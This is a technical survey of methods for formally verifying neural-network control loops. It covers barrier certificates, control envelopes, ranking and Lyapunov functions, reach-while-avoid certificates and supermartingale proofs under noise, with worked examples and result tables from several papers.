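One way to check a barrier condition is with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for values that satisfy a logical combination of equations and inequalities. The user queries it for a state that violates the condition. If the solver returns "unsat", no such state exists, so the condition holds. If it returns "sat", it also supplies a violating state. The solver dReal, which many papers use because it handles functions such as sine and tanh, can also return "δ-sat", which means that a slightly relaxed version of the query has a solution. That result neither proves nor refutes the condition.

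The alternative is to treat the whole expression as one large network and compute linear bounds for it, as reachability tools do. Li and colleagues do this with α,β-CROWN, which applies branch and bound to boxes of states and can process tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. They argue that SMT solvers typically scale worse partly because these solvers make little use of such hardware.

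The noise-free running example needs no splitting. The barrier B(y) = |y| - 2 is a small network, since |y| = ReLU(y) + ReLU(-y). For states in [-2, 2], the next state y lies in [-1, 1]. The linear upper bounds on the two neurons are then (y + 1)/2 and (1 - y)/2, which add to 1, so B is at most -1 after the step.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, enclose the neural controller in a polynomial approximation and use sum-of-squares methods to search for a neural barrier. If they cannot find a valid one, they retrain the controller with the failed candidate as a penalty. They report results for systems with up to 12 dimensions.

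### Continuous time and the kinks in ReLU

Continuous time makes the check harder because the condition involves the gradient of B. The slope of a ReLU neuron jumps from 0 to 1 where the neuron switches on, so the slope can take both values on any piece of the state space that contains this kink. Splitting the state space into smaller pieces leaves fewer states in the pieces that contain the kink, but does not reduce the uncertainty about the slope in those pieces.

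For example, B(x₁, x₂) = |x₁| + |x₂| - 2 is zero along the edge of a diamond and has no gradient at the corners. A trajectory that leaves a corner immediately enters one of the adjoining linear pieces, so it is enough to check the rate of change using the gradient of each piece that meets there. This check is exact, but a large network has very many pieces to check.

Vertovec and colleagues avoid kinks by using tanh, a smooth activation function, in all their experiments. The gradient of the network is then a product of one matrix per layer, and the entries of each matrix vary with the state. To bound such products, they use McCormick relaxation. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p - p₀)(q - q₀) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

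pq ≥ p₀q + pq₀ - p₀q₀

The right-hand side is linear in p and q, so linear bounds on the factors give a linear bound on the product. The same method bounds the product of the gradient and the plant dynamics, using first-order Taylor expansions to enclose the dynamics.

The method divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. For each simplex, it tries both to prove that the conditions hold and to prove that a violation exists. If neither attempt succeeds, it cuts the simplex across its longest edge. Most of the cuts fall where B or its required rate of change is close to zero.

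The six test systems have two to four state variables. The table compares the results with those from dReal on the same trained networks.

| Neurons per hidden layer of the barrier | Regions examined | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | Not compared |
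| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Not compared |

The method was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two systems where dReal finished, and it ran on an old desktop graphics card. But the last row shows that the number of regions can reach millions even with a small network and at most four state variables.

For systems with a control input, Vertovec and colleagues verify a control barrier function. This proves that in every state inside the barrier, at least one permitted command keeps the system safe, but not that a particular controller gives one. In the noise-free running example, B(x) = |x| - 2 is a valid control barrier function if u may take any value between -2 and 2, but a controller that always outputs zero takes the state from 2 to 2.4 and out of the set. One can use a control barrier function with a network by adding a filter that overrides unsafe commands, but proving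 the network safe without a filter requires putting the network's own output into the condition.

### Staying inside a proved envelope

VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, reuses safety proofs that engineers have already written for the control rules of some systems. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of commands in each state. The proof, written in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations, shows that the system stays safe forever if every command is within the envelope. It also provides an invariant. The remaining step is to prove that the network outputs a permitted command for every state in the invariant.

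For the running example with noise, the envelope has the invariant |x| ≤ 2 and permits any u for which |1.2x + u| ≤ 1.4, since noise of at most 0.6 then cannot push the state beyond 2. At x = 2, the permitted commands run from -3.8 to -1, and the network outputs -1.4. Throughout the invariant, the network gives |1.2x + u| = 0.5|x| ≤ 1, so its commands are always permitted.

This last check involves only the network. Checking the network alone is normally not enough, but here the envelope already accounts for the plant. If the plant changes to x' = 2x + u + w, the envelope changes to require a command between -5.4 and -2.6 at x = 2, and the network fails the check.

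Envelopes for real systems involve polynomials and complicated combinations of "and" and "or", while most network verifiers accept only simple linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which works in three stages:

1. It replaces the polynomials with linear approximations and divides the input space into regions with simpler conditions.
2. It passes these conditions to an ordinary network verifier.
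3. If the verifier reports a possible violation, Mosaic finds the surrounding region on which the ReLU network is linear and uses an SMT solver to check the original polynomials there.

For one aircraft problem, a straightforward rewriting of the condition could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

They applied this to the VerticalCAS networks, which have six hidden layers of 45 neurons. There is one network for each previous advisory, and they checked eight of them for intruders in level flight. The two networks used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. Finding all their violations took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network and gave 5,259 to 49,428 violating regions per network. In one case, the network first tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, which leads to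 a near collision six seconds later. The two proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and a partial search found violations for the same two networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

VerSAILLE needs a suitable envelope, which may not exist for a new system. An envelope may also be stricter than necessary, so a command outside it is not always dangerous. The networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified were also small, with at most 270 neurons, in VerticalCAS.

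### Certificates proposed by a language model

A barrier can be a formula rather than a network. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the formula, along with a controller if the system needs one. A program turns the certificate conditions into separate statements to prove, tests each on sampled states, and then sends it either to SMT solvers or to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step. If the solvers time out or return "δ-sat", the statement also goes to Lean. A language model writes the Lean proof and revises it using the error messages, but it cannot change the statement.

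One of their examples has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₁

dx₂/dt = -0.3x₁ - 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ - 0.1x₁³ + u₂

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed the controller u₁ = -x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₂ = -x₂/(1 + x₂²). With the sign changed to match the convention used here, its barrier was

B(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² - 1

B is at most -0.64 at the start. The unsafe disc is at least 2√2 - 1 ≈ 1.83 from the origin, so B is positive there. SMT solvers quickly confirmed both conditions and the limits on the commands.

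The remaining condition is that B falls everywhere on the unit circle. Two of the solvers cannot handle the cosine, dReal needs a bounded state space, and the fourth, cvc5, timed out after 30 seconds. Lean accepted the third attempt at a proof. On the unit circle, the controller contributes at least x₁² + x₂² = 1 to the rate at which B falls. The product x₁x₂ is at most 0.5 in size and has a coefficient of at most 1.4, so that term reduces the rate by at most 0.7. The cosine term never reduces it, so B falls at a rate of at least 0.3.

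Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 problems, including both stability and safety problems, and it proved 81. It proved 63 without feedback to the model, 57 with SMT alone, and 60 with Lean alone. Of the 81 successful certificates, SMT solvers alone could verify all 41 for polynomial systems but only 18 of the other 40.

The comparison with older tools shows why the exact conditions matter. On 51 problems that at least one older tool supported, those tools reported 19 successes, but only 11 remained when Cao and colleagues checked the original conditions without relaxing them, for example by no longer accepting "δ-sat". LLM2Cert proved 40. But its certificates and controllers are short formulas, which are much easier to reason about than a trained network, so it may do less well on neural controllers.

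### Choosing between certificates and reachable sets

| | Certificate | Reachable sets |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered | Unlimited | A fixed horizon |
| What someone must find | A suitable function | Nothing beyond the tool's settings |
| States to check | All states inside the barrier | Only states near actual runs |
| Effect of approximation errors | Limited to one step | Can build up from step to step |
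| Requirements with a deadline | Poor fit | Good fit |

A certificate is also easy to recheck with a different verifier, and the proof applies to any new initial set inside the barrier. But the number of regions to check can grow quickly with the number of state variables. Reachability tools have handled a model with 72 state variables over a short horizon, while Vertovec and colleagues went no higher than four.

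A safety proof for unlimited time can be weaker in other respects than one for a limited time. In the competition's cruise control problem, the car in front brakes, but the proof covers only five seconds. Teuber and colleagues prove safety for unlimited time, but they assume that the car in front drives at a constant speed forever. An engineer would want a proof that covers braking for however long the car in front brakes.

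The two methods also work well together. If the starting states are outside the barrier, a reachability tool can compute successive reachable sets until one lies entirely inside it. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the loop is safe forever. The certificate then only has to cover the system's long-term behaviour, and the reachability computation can be short.

### When no certificate turns up

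A loop can be safe even if a candidate barrier violates a barrier condition. The step from 1 to -0.1 that the verifier found in the running example showed only that the candidate was wrong. Showing that the loop itself is unsafe requires finding a run from a starting state to an unsafe one.

Sometimes no candidate of the chosen shape can work, however much training data is used. In the running example, if a linear function B(x) = ax + b is at most zero on the initial set, it is also at most zero on a region that extends forever in at least one direction and therefore contains unsafe states. No linear barrier exists, although the loop is safe. Standard optimization methods reportedly cannot find a polynomial barrier of degree below 6 for one of the systems that Vertovec and colleagues verified with a network.

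It may also be impossible to know in advance how complex the function has to be. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) deals with Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles at a given point. Some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. For linear plants with ReLU controllers, no algorithm can use the controller's weights to compute an upper limit on the degree needed.

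Every safe discrete-time loop has a barrier, namely the function B that is -1 on every reachable state and 1 everywhere else, but this function may have no usable formula. Suppose that every safe ReLU loop with a linear plant had a barrier that was a ReLU network with rational weights. One program could then search for a violating run while another tried all such networks in turn. One of them would always succeed, which would decide safety for all these loops and contradict the undecidability result. So a larger network may help with a particular loop, but no architecture will work for all of them.

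How the search fails suggests what to change. If the verifier keeps finding violations that move only slightly between rounds, the learner probably needs a larger margin. If violations keep appearing in the same place despite retraining, the barrier's shape may be too simple, or the controller may be unsafe there. In either case, simulating from nearby states is worthwhile before training a larger barrier. If the verifier times out or returns "δ-sat" without finding a violation, the candidate may be correct, and a different verifier might prove it.

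If the full check still takes too much computation, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu suggest checking the barrier while the system runs (*Formal verification of neural certificates done dynamically*, 2025). Their monitor verifies the conditions only in a region around the current state, which requires much less computation. The monitor can detect an incorrect barrier before it causes harm, but it guarantees safety only for a short time ahead.

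## Proving that a goal is reached without noise

A barrier function cannot show that a loop makes progress. For example, B(x) = |x| - 2 would be an equally good barrier for a loop that stays at x = 2 forever. Proving that a loop reaches its goal requires a measure of the remaining distance, and the simplest such measure is a ranking function.

### Counting down to the target

For a noise-free loop x' = g(x), a function V is a ranking function if there are numbers L and ε > 0 such that every state x outside the target satisfies two conditions:

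1. V(x) ≥ L.
2. V(g(x)) ≤ V(x) - ε.

Suppose a run has stayed outside the target for k steps. By condition 2, V is at most V(x₀) - kε, and by condition 1, it is at least L. So a run can stay outside the target for at most (V(x₀) - L)/ε steps.

In the running example, V(x) = |x| falls by more than 0.3 at every step outside the target. With L = 0 and a start at 2, k is at most 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7, so the proof guarantees arrival within seven steps, although every run in fact arrives within two. Setting L = 0.6 lowers the bound to five steps. It is still loose because it counts every fall as 0.3, when the first fall from 2 is 1. The function log₂|x| falls by exactly 1 at each step and gives the correct bound of two. A badly scaled V can therefore prove arrival but give only a loose bound on when it happens.

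Each step must reduce |x| by at least a fixed amount until the run reaches the target. Suppose a steady wind adds 0.3 to the state at every step, so the loop becomes x' = 0.5x + 0.3. A run that starts at 2 goes to 1.3, then 0.95, then 0.775. |x| falls at every step, but by less each time, and the run approaches 0.6 from above without ever entering the target.

### Approaching, reaching and staying

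Control engineers more often use a Lyapunov function V for an equilibrium x*, which is a state that the loop never leaves once it is there. V must be zero at x*, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step from any state other than x*. Such a function proves that runs starting close enough to x* stay close and converge to it. In the running example, |x| is a Lyapunov function for x* = 0, and the run 2, 1, 0.5, … approaches 0 but never reaches it.

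A run that converges to x* still reaches the target if the target contains a small region around x*, because the run must eventually enter that region. To bound the arrival time, Li and colleagues require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ per step. While V > c, each step therefore lowers V by more than κc, so V is also a ranking function for reaching the set where V ≤ c. V cannot rise afterwards, so the run stays in that set. In the running example, κ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, so κc is 0.3, the same fall as before.

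A Lyapunov function may be valid only near the equilibrium, in which case it can't be used to prove anything about trajectories that start further away. For proofs about a given initial set, *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2025) therefore also requires the whole set to lie inside a level set {V ≤ β} on which the Lyapunov conditions hold everywhere.

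### Avoiding the unsafe set on the way

A single function can prove arrival and safety together. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use a reach-while-avoid certificate, which is a function V, bounded below, with numbers α > β and ε > 0 such that:

1. V(x) ≤ β for every starting state.
2. V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state.
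3. V(g(x)) ≤ V(x) - ε for every state x outside the target with V(x) ≤ β.

V is at most β at the start of a run and keeps decreasing until the run reaches the target. V therefore stays below α until then, so the run avoids the unsafe set, and by the ranking argument, it must reach the target. States with V between β and α form a buffer that no run enters before reaching the target, and condition 3 does not apply to them.

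For the running example, V(x) = |x| works with β = 2, α = 3 and ε = 0.3.

### A spacecraft that has to dock

Mandal and colleagues applied this to a 12 kg spacecraft that must dock with another one. Its state is two position coordinates and two velocities, and the network sets two thrusts of up to 1 newton each. At d metres from the other spacecraft, its speed must not exceed about 0.2 + 0.00205d metres per second, the same limit as in the competition's docking problem.

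They first trained networks of several sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated each on 4,000 random runs. The smallest, with two layers of four neurons, never broke the speed limit but docked in only 10% of runs. Networks with two layers of 8, 16 or 32 neurons always docked but obeyed the limit in only 5% to 30% of runs. The network with two layers of 64 neurons docked and obeyed the limit in every run. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, so a proof that needs one copy of the network per step would have been very large.

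The proofs used smaller networks, with two layers of 20 neurons for the controller and two layers of 30 for the certificate. The usual loop of learner and verifier trained both networks together, with Marabou, which is sound and complete for ReLU networks, as the verifier. The proof therefore covers a controller that was adjusted during training to suit the certificate, and it does not apply to the 64-neuron network that did so well in simulation.

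Ordinary certificates mostly failed, and Mandal and colleagues improved on them with filtering, which fixes V in advance at -10 in the target and 1.2 in the unsafe set. The network supplies V elsewhere. With β = 1 and α just above it, condition 2 then holds automatically. The last step into the target also becomes easy to learn, whereas without filtering an untrained network might give target states a value above β. The verifier needs to check only that each step from a state outside the target with V ≤ β avoids the unsafe set and either lowers V by ε or lands in the target.

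In the running example, any state up to 1.2 in size reaches the target in one step, so the decrease condition only has to hold for larger states, where the decrease is more than 0.6. This lowers the bound on the arrival time from five steps to three.

Each task started in a square around the docking point, and the unsafe set included everything more than a metre outside that square. Each task had five trials, with a limit of 12 hours. Without filtering, only one trial succeeded, on the smallest square, where both coordinates lie between -1 and 1 metre. With filtering, all five trials succeeded on each square with coordinates up to 2 metres, two of five succeeded at 3 metres, and none succeeded at 4 or 5 metres.

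These certificates guarantee only that V falls by at least ε = 10⁻⁷ at each step outside the target. If V ranges over one unit there, the ranking argument allows up to ten million steps, so the proof guarantees docking but gives no useful deadline. Rounding is also a concern, because 10⁻⁷ is about the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1. The proof covers the speed only at the sampling instants.

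### One certificate or a chain

Mandal and colleagues covered larger squares by building a sequence of controllers, each with its own certificate. The first brings the spacecraft from a small square to the docking point. The second starts from a larger square, and its target is the set where the first certificate is at most β, since the first controller can finish from there. The third targets the corresponding set for the second, and so on. A switching rule picks the innermost controller whose starting set contains the current state, runs it until it reaches its target, and then switches to the next controller inward. Each stage takes finitely many steps, so the whole sequence does too.

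| Largest starting coordinate | Certificates | Earlier stages | Mean total time | Last stage succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 | – | 1.9 h | 5 of 5 |
| 3 m | 1 | – | 1.8 h | 2 of 5 |
| 3 m | 2 | 2 m | 2.6 h | 5 of 5 |
| 5 m | 2 | 3 m | 3.0 h | 5 of 5 |
| 5 m | 4 | 2, 3, 4 m | 3.8 h | 5 of 5 |
| 7 m | 3 | 3, 5 m | 2.8 h | 5 of 5 |
| 7 m | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 m | 4.4 h | 5 of 5 |
| 11 m | 5 | 3, 5, 7, 9 m | 7.7 h | 5 of 5 |

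The 11-metre square has 13 times the area of the largest square that a single certificate covered. The fastest trial took 5.7 hours in total and the slowest 9.1.

These times somewhat understate how long the whole process takes, because they count only the fastest of the five trials for every earlier stage. The success rates also overstate reliability, because they cover only the last stage. The 11-metre chain begins with the 3-metre certificate, which three of five trials failed to produce.

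A chain seems worthwhile once single certificates start to fail, but more stages are not always better. For 7 metres, adding two stages made the process take more than 50% longer. Choosing the intermediate squares is still guesswork, since Mandal and colleagues leave good rules for it to future work. The proof also covers a system that switches between up to five networks, so it doesn't help someone who has to verify one existing network.

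### Many vehicles at once

A single V for a group of vehicles takes the states of all of them as input, so it quickly becomes too large to verify. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each vehicle its own Lyapunov function and barrier. They let one vehicle's Lyapunov function rise for a while if its neighbours' Lyapunov functions are large, provided that the group as a whole makes progress.

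For two vehicles, the conditions might be

dV₁/dt ≤ -V₁

dV₂/dt ≤ 0.5V₁ - V₂

If V₁ = 4 and V₂ = 1, the second function may rise at a rate of up to 1. But the sum V₁ + V₂ always falls at a rate of at least half its value, so both functions go to zero. For larger groups, the coefficients form a matrix. Zhou and colleagues require its off-diagonal entries to be non-negative and all its eigenvalues to have negative real parts. These conditions guarantee that some weighted sum of the functions falls in the same way. The result is stronger than a reach-while-avoid proof, because every vehicle reaches its goal and stays there, and the barriers keep it safe for all time.

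The largest case that they trained and verified directly was a platoon of six vehicles behind a leader, which took about 7,200 seconds, compared with 2,200 for three vehicles. Attempts with 30 and 300 vehicles timed out. They also list a platoon of 300 as covered, by reusing the controllers and certificates from the platoon of three. But their reuse theorem, as stated, requires a map that sends each vehicle of the new system to a different vehicle of the verified one, so it permits reuse only in systems of the same size or smaller. The claim for 300 needs another argument, including a check that the matrix condition still holds.

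The proofs also rely on neural networks that approximate the vehicles' dynamics. Zhou and colleagues add a margin for the approximation error, but they measure that error only at grid points and use the maximum as a bound everywhere. This is sound only if the error between grid points never exceeds that maximum.

### Letting the function rise for a while

Sometimes a controller has to move away from the goal first. A pendulum with a weak motor must swing back and forth to gather speed before it can stand upright, so an obvious measure of progress, such as the angle from upright, goes up and down. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, require only that a weighted average of the next M values is below the current one:

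(σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M))/M < V(x₀)

The weights σ are non-negative and average at least 1. With M = 2 and weights 0.4 and 1.6, a run where V goes from 2 to 2.4 to 0.9 meets the condition at its first step, because the weighted average of 2.4 and 0.9 is 1.2.

For three systems, they trained controllers and certificates together and proved the condition with α,β-CROWN. On the pendulum, the region from which they could prove convergence grew from a size of 42.9 with M = 1 to 76.7 with M = 2 and 89.6 with M = 3. On a path-following task and a simplified quadrotor, the region grew by only about 10%. Verification took longer because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state.

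For controllers trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, Long and colleagues used M = 15 and M = 20 and checked the condition only on sampled states, up to a million. All the samples passed, but this does not prove that the condition holds for every state.

Averaging causes a problem when there is an unsafe set. In the example above, the run starts in the set where V ≤ 2 and leaves it at the next step, so that set no longer works as a barrier. A reach-avoid proof would need a separate check that the intermediate states are safe. Long and colleagues also show how to convert their functions into ordinary Lyapunov functions, so averaging does not make more loops provable in principle, but it does make a suitable function easier to find. It is reasonable to try M = 1 first, and to increase M if simulated runs reach the goal but V keeps rising briefly along the way.

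### How failures show

Violations close to the target often mean that the required decrease is too large there. In the running example with ε = 0.4, the state 0.61 violates the condition because |x| decreases by only 0.305, even though the system reaches the target in that step. This can be fixed with a smaller ε, a differently scaled V, or a rule that counts landing in the target as progress.

Close to an equilibrium, the decrease in a Lyapunov function shrinks to zero, and a verifier that works with bounds cannot distinguish a tiny decrease from none. Learned controllers also tend to settle near the intended point rather than exactly at it. Long and colleagues therefore exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the check, as do Edwards and colleagues when they use the solver dReal. Zhou and colleagues must also exclude such a region because their condition includes a positive margin,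 which would require the next value of V to be negative at the equilibrium, where V is zero. With this exclusion, the proof shows only that runs reach the excluded region. Proving that they stay near it requires an invariant level set around it.

Violations at the edge of the region usually have a different cause. The verifier checks only a box of states, and a run can leave that box even while V falls. For example, with V = |x| and the loop x' = -0.9x on the box [-1, 2], V falls by 10% per step, but a run at 2 jumps to -1.8, outside the box. Li and colleagues therefore also require the next state to be in the box for every state with V below a chosen level ρ. If this condition fails, one can lower ρ (to 1 in this example) or enlarge the box.

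Training can also satisfy the decrease condition uselessly by giving nearly every state a value above β, because the condition applies only where V ≤ β. The violations then appear in the starting set. Mandal and colleagues counter this by including enough starting states in the training data.

If violations persist in the middle of the region, the closed loop may really get stuck. No ranking function can decrease at every step around a cycle, so a long simulation from the violating state is worth running and may reveal one. If some starting state leads to a rest point or cycle outside the target, the requirement is false.

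### After arrival

A reach-while-avoid certificate proves nothing about the time after the run first enters the target. Condition 3 does not apply to states in the target, so the next step may lead anywhere. Suppose we change the running example so that every state in the target jumps to 3. V(x) = |x| still meets all three conditions, but every run becomes unsafe one step after it arrives. Edwards and colleagues give the same warning. Mandal and colleagues define their task as avoiding the unsafe set at all times, which is more than their certificate proves. This limitation hardly matters for docking if the manoeuvre ends on arrival, but it would matter for a drone that has to hover at its goal.

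Safety becomes permanent if we also check that every step from the target leads to a state with V ≤ β. The run may then leave the target, but it stays safe and must return, which is a first step towards recurrence.

To prove that the run stays, Edwards and colleagues add a second function, an ordinary barrier that treats the target as the starting set and everything outside a slightly larger final set as unsafe. They call the pair a reach-avoid-remain certificate. In the running example, the final set can be any slightly larger interval, such as |x| ≤ 0.7. The function |x| - 0.6 serves as the barrier because a state in the target moves to one of size at most 0.3.

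| Certificate | Approaches a point | Reaches the target | Avoids the unsafe set | Stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking function | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lyapunov function | Yes | If the point lies well inside it | If the starting level set contains no unsafe state | Eventually |
| Reach-while-avoid | No | Yes | Until arrival | No |
| Reach-avoid-remain | No | Yes | Always | In the final set |

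The stronger proof need not take much longer. Edwards and colleagues' tool, Fossil 2.0, produced reach-avoid-remain certificates for two continuous-time systems, succeeding in all ten trials on each and taking about 25 seconds on average. But both systems had only two state variables, and nearly all the controllers in the team's tests were linear.

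## Proving reach-avoid with a stated probability under noise

Under noise, there are often runs that never reach the target. In the noisy running example, x' = 0.5x + w, a disturbance of 0.6 at every step can keep the loop out of the target forever, so no ranking function exists. But that sequence of disturbances has probability zero, so the loop can still meet a weaker requirement. From every starting state, the probability of reaching the target without first entering the unsafe set must be at least p. A certificate for this requirement only has to decrease on average at each step.

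### Supermartingales

A gambler's money is a supermartingale if every bet is fair or unfavourable, because its expected value after the next bet is never more than its present value, whatever has happened so far. For example, a gambler who starts with 1 euro and stakes everything on a fair coin in each round either doubles the money or loses it all, so its expected next value equals its present value.

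The proofs use two facts about supermartingales that never go below zero. The first is that, with probability one, they converge to some finite value. The gambler's money, for example, ends up at zero. The second bounds the chance of ever reaching a high level λ:

P(sup V ≥ λ) ≤ E[V at the start]/λ

The gambler reaches 8 euros only by winning three times in a row, which has probability 1/8, exactly the bound. To see why the bound holds in general, suppose the gambler stops on reaching λ. Stopping cannot raise the average, so the average final amount is at most the starting amount. The gambler ends with at least λ after stopping and at least zero otherwise, so the average is also at least λ times the probability of stopping. That probability is therefore at most the starting amount divided by λ.

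For a control loop, the random quantity is a function V of the state. With V(x) = x²/4, a state of 0.8 has V = 0.16. The next state lies between -0.2 and 1, so V may rise to 0.25, but on average it falls to 0.07. Because V can rise, a level set of V no longer confines every run. The second fact instead limits how likely a run is to climb from a low level to a high one.

### Three certificates side by side

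Ranking supermartingales were originally used to prove that programs with random choices terminate. Stochastic barrier functions extend barrier functions to systems with noise. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) combined the two into reach-avoid supermartingales.

| | Ranking supermartingale | Stochastic barrier function | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
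|---|---|---|---|
| All states | V ≥ 0 | V ≥ 0 | V ≥ 0 |
| Starting states | No condition | V ≤ 1 | V ≤ 1 |
| Unsafe states | No condition | V ≥ 1/(1 - p) | V ≥ 1/(1 - p) |
| Expected next value | At most V - ε | At most V | At most V - ε |
| Where that must hold | Outside the target | Where V ≤ 1/(1 - p) | Outside the target, where V ≤ 1/(1 - p) |
| What it proves | Arrival with probability one | Safety forever with probability at least p | Reach-avoid with probability at least p |

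Here ε is a fixed positive number. A stochastic barrier function cannot be required to decrease by ε at every step, because a function that is never negative cannot keep falling by a fixed amount forever.

The proof for reach-avoid supermartingales has four steps:

1. Follow V along a run, and stop when the run enters the target or V reaches 1/(1 - p). If the run enters the target, count V as zero from then on.
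2. Until the run stops, V falls by at least ε per step on average and never goes below zero. The expected number of steps before stopping is therefore at most V(x₀)/ε, so the run stops with probability one.
3. The stopped quantity is a supermartingale that starts at 1 or less. By the bound above, it ever reaches 1/(1 - p) with probability at most 1 - p.
4. With probability at least p, the run therefore stops in the target, and V was below 1/(1 - p) all the way. Every unsafe state has V ≥ 1/(1 - p), so the run avoided them all.

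Žikelić and colleagues use the convergence theorem in step 2. The shorter argument given here comes from *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024).

Like the noise-free version, this certificate covers a run only until it reaches the target. For longer tasks, one can chain such certificates along a task graph or use Streett supermartingales, which cover all omega-regular requirements.

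The probability p is taken over the noise in the model, which these methods assume is independent from step to step. Wind gusts that last several seconds violate this assumption unless the model includes the wind as part of the state.

### The noisy example

The noise has mean zero and variance 1.2²/12 = 0.12, so the expected square of the next state is 0.25x² + 0.12. For V(x) = x²/4, the expected next value is therefore x²/16 + 0.03, and the expected fall is

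3x²/16 - 0.03

The expected decrease in V is smallest at the edge of the target, |x| = 0.6, where it is 0.0375. V is at most 1 on the starting set [1, 2] and at least 9/4 on the unsafe set |x| ≥ 3. Setting 1/(1 - p) = 9/4 gives p = 5/9.

The true probability is 1, since no disturbances can drive the loop out of [-2, 2] and it visits the target with probability one. Other certificates for the same loop get closer:

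| V(x) | Smallest expected fall outside the target | Smallest value on the unsafe set | Certified probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/4 | 0.0375 | 9/4 | 5/9, about 55.6% |
| (x/2)⁴ | 0.0019 | 81/16 | 65/81, about 80.2% |
| (x/2)⁶ | None, V rises near the target | 729/64 | – |
| x²/4 up to \|x\| = 2, then 1 + 99(\|x\| - 2) | 0.0375 | 100 | 99% |

Higher powers make V larger on the unsafe set relative to the starting set, but also give more weight to unlucky disturbances. At the edge of the target, the sixth power rises on average, so it is not a valid certificate.

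The last function in the table avoids this problem by becoming steep only beyond 2, where the loop never goes. Replacing 99 with a larger number brings p arbitrarily close to 1. But p can never equal 1, because 1/(1 - p) would then be infinite, and Žikelić and colleagues exclude that case when there is an unsafe set. However, the barrier function |x| - 2 already proves safety for every sequence of disturbances, and x²/4 is a ranking supermartingale, which proves arrival with probability one. Together they prove reach-avoid with probability one. If the noise is bounded, a separate safety proof of this kind is worth trying.

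The certified 55.6% is a lower bound that holds even from the worst starting state, so it doesn't mean that 44.4% of runs fail. From x₀ = 1, V starts at 1/4 instead of 1, so the same certificate proves a success probability of at least 8/9.

Some of the gap can come from poor scaling. The function (x² + 4)/8 is also 1 at x = 2, but it is only 13/8 at x = 3, so it certifies a probability of only 5/13, or about 38%. Subtracting its minimum of 0.5 and rescaling it to equal 1 at x = 2 gives x²/4 again, which certifies 5/9, or about 56%. Žikelić and colleagues apply this correction after training.

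The certificate also bounds the arrival time. By step 2 of the proof, a run from x₀ = 2 takes at most 1/0.0375 ≈ 27 steps on average. This gives only a weak deadline, since up to 27% of runs could still be outside the target after 100 steps. A better bound uses the proportional fall in x²/4. Outside the target, x²/4 is more than 0.09, and its expected next value is at most 7/12 of its present value. The probability that a run has not arrived after t steps is therefore at most (7/12)ᵗ/0.09, which is about 0.02% for t = 20.

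### Checking a certificate that is a network

For a neural controller, V is usually a second neural network. A learner and a verifier produce it in the same kind of loop as for barrier functions. Applying a smooth, always positive function to the network's output guarantees V ≥ 0. The verifier must still check the other conditions at infinitely many states, and one of them contains an expected value that has no simple formula.

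Žikelić and colleagues solve this with a grid. They cover the state space with cells and use interval arithmetic to bound V over each cell that touches the starting set or the unsafe set. For the expected fall, they check a stricter condition at each grid point z outside the target where V may be below 1/(1 - p):

E[V(f(z, π(z), w))] < V(z) - τK, with K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)

Every state is within τ of some grid point z. L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the certificate V, the plant and the controller. The command at the state therefore differs from the command at z by at most L_π τ, and the next state differs by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ. V then differs by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ at the next state and by at most L_V τ at the present state. These two bounds add up to τK, so the condition at z guarantees a fall at every state within τ of z.

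In the running example on [-4, 4], V = x²/4 has L_V = 2, the plant has L_f = 1.2, and the controller has L_π = 0.7, which gives K = 6.08. The tightest states are at the edge of the target, where V's expected fall is 0.0375, so τ must be slightly below 0.006 and the verifier needs about 400 grid points. Near the target, the expected fall changes by only about 0.225 per unit of x, so K is 27 times larger than necessary there, partly because of the same dependency error as in interval arithmetic.

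To bound the expected value, the verifier also splits the disturbances into cells. It multiplies the largest value of V over each cell by the probability of that cell and adds the results. At x = 1, where V = 0.25, the next state lies in [-0.1, 1.1]. With a single cell, the bound is 1.1²/4 = 0.3025, which is too high to prove that V falls in expectation. With four equal cells, the largest values are 0.01, 0.0625, 0.16 and 0.3025. Their average is 0.134, which is below 0.25 and so proves the fall at this point. The true expected value is 0.0925. The method needs noise that is bounded or has independent components, which a change of variables can make bounded.

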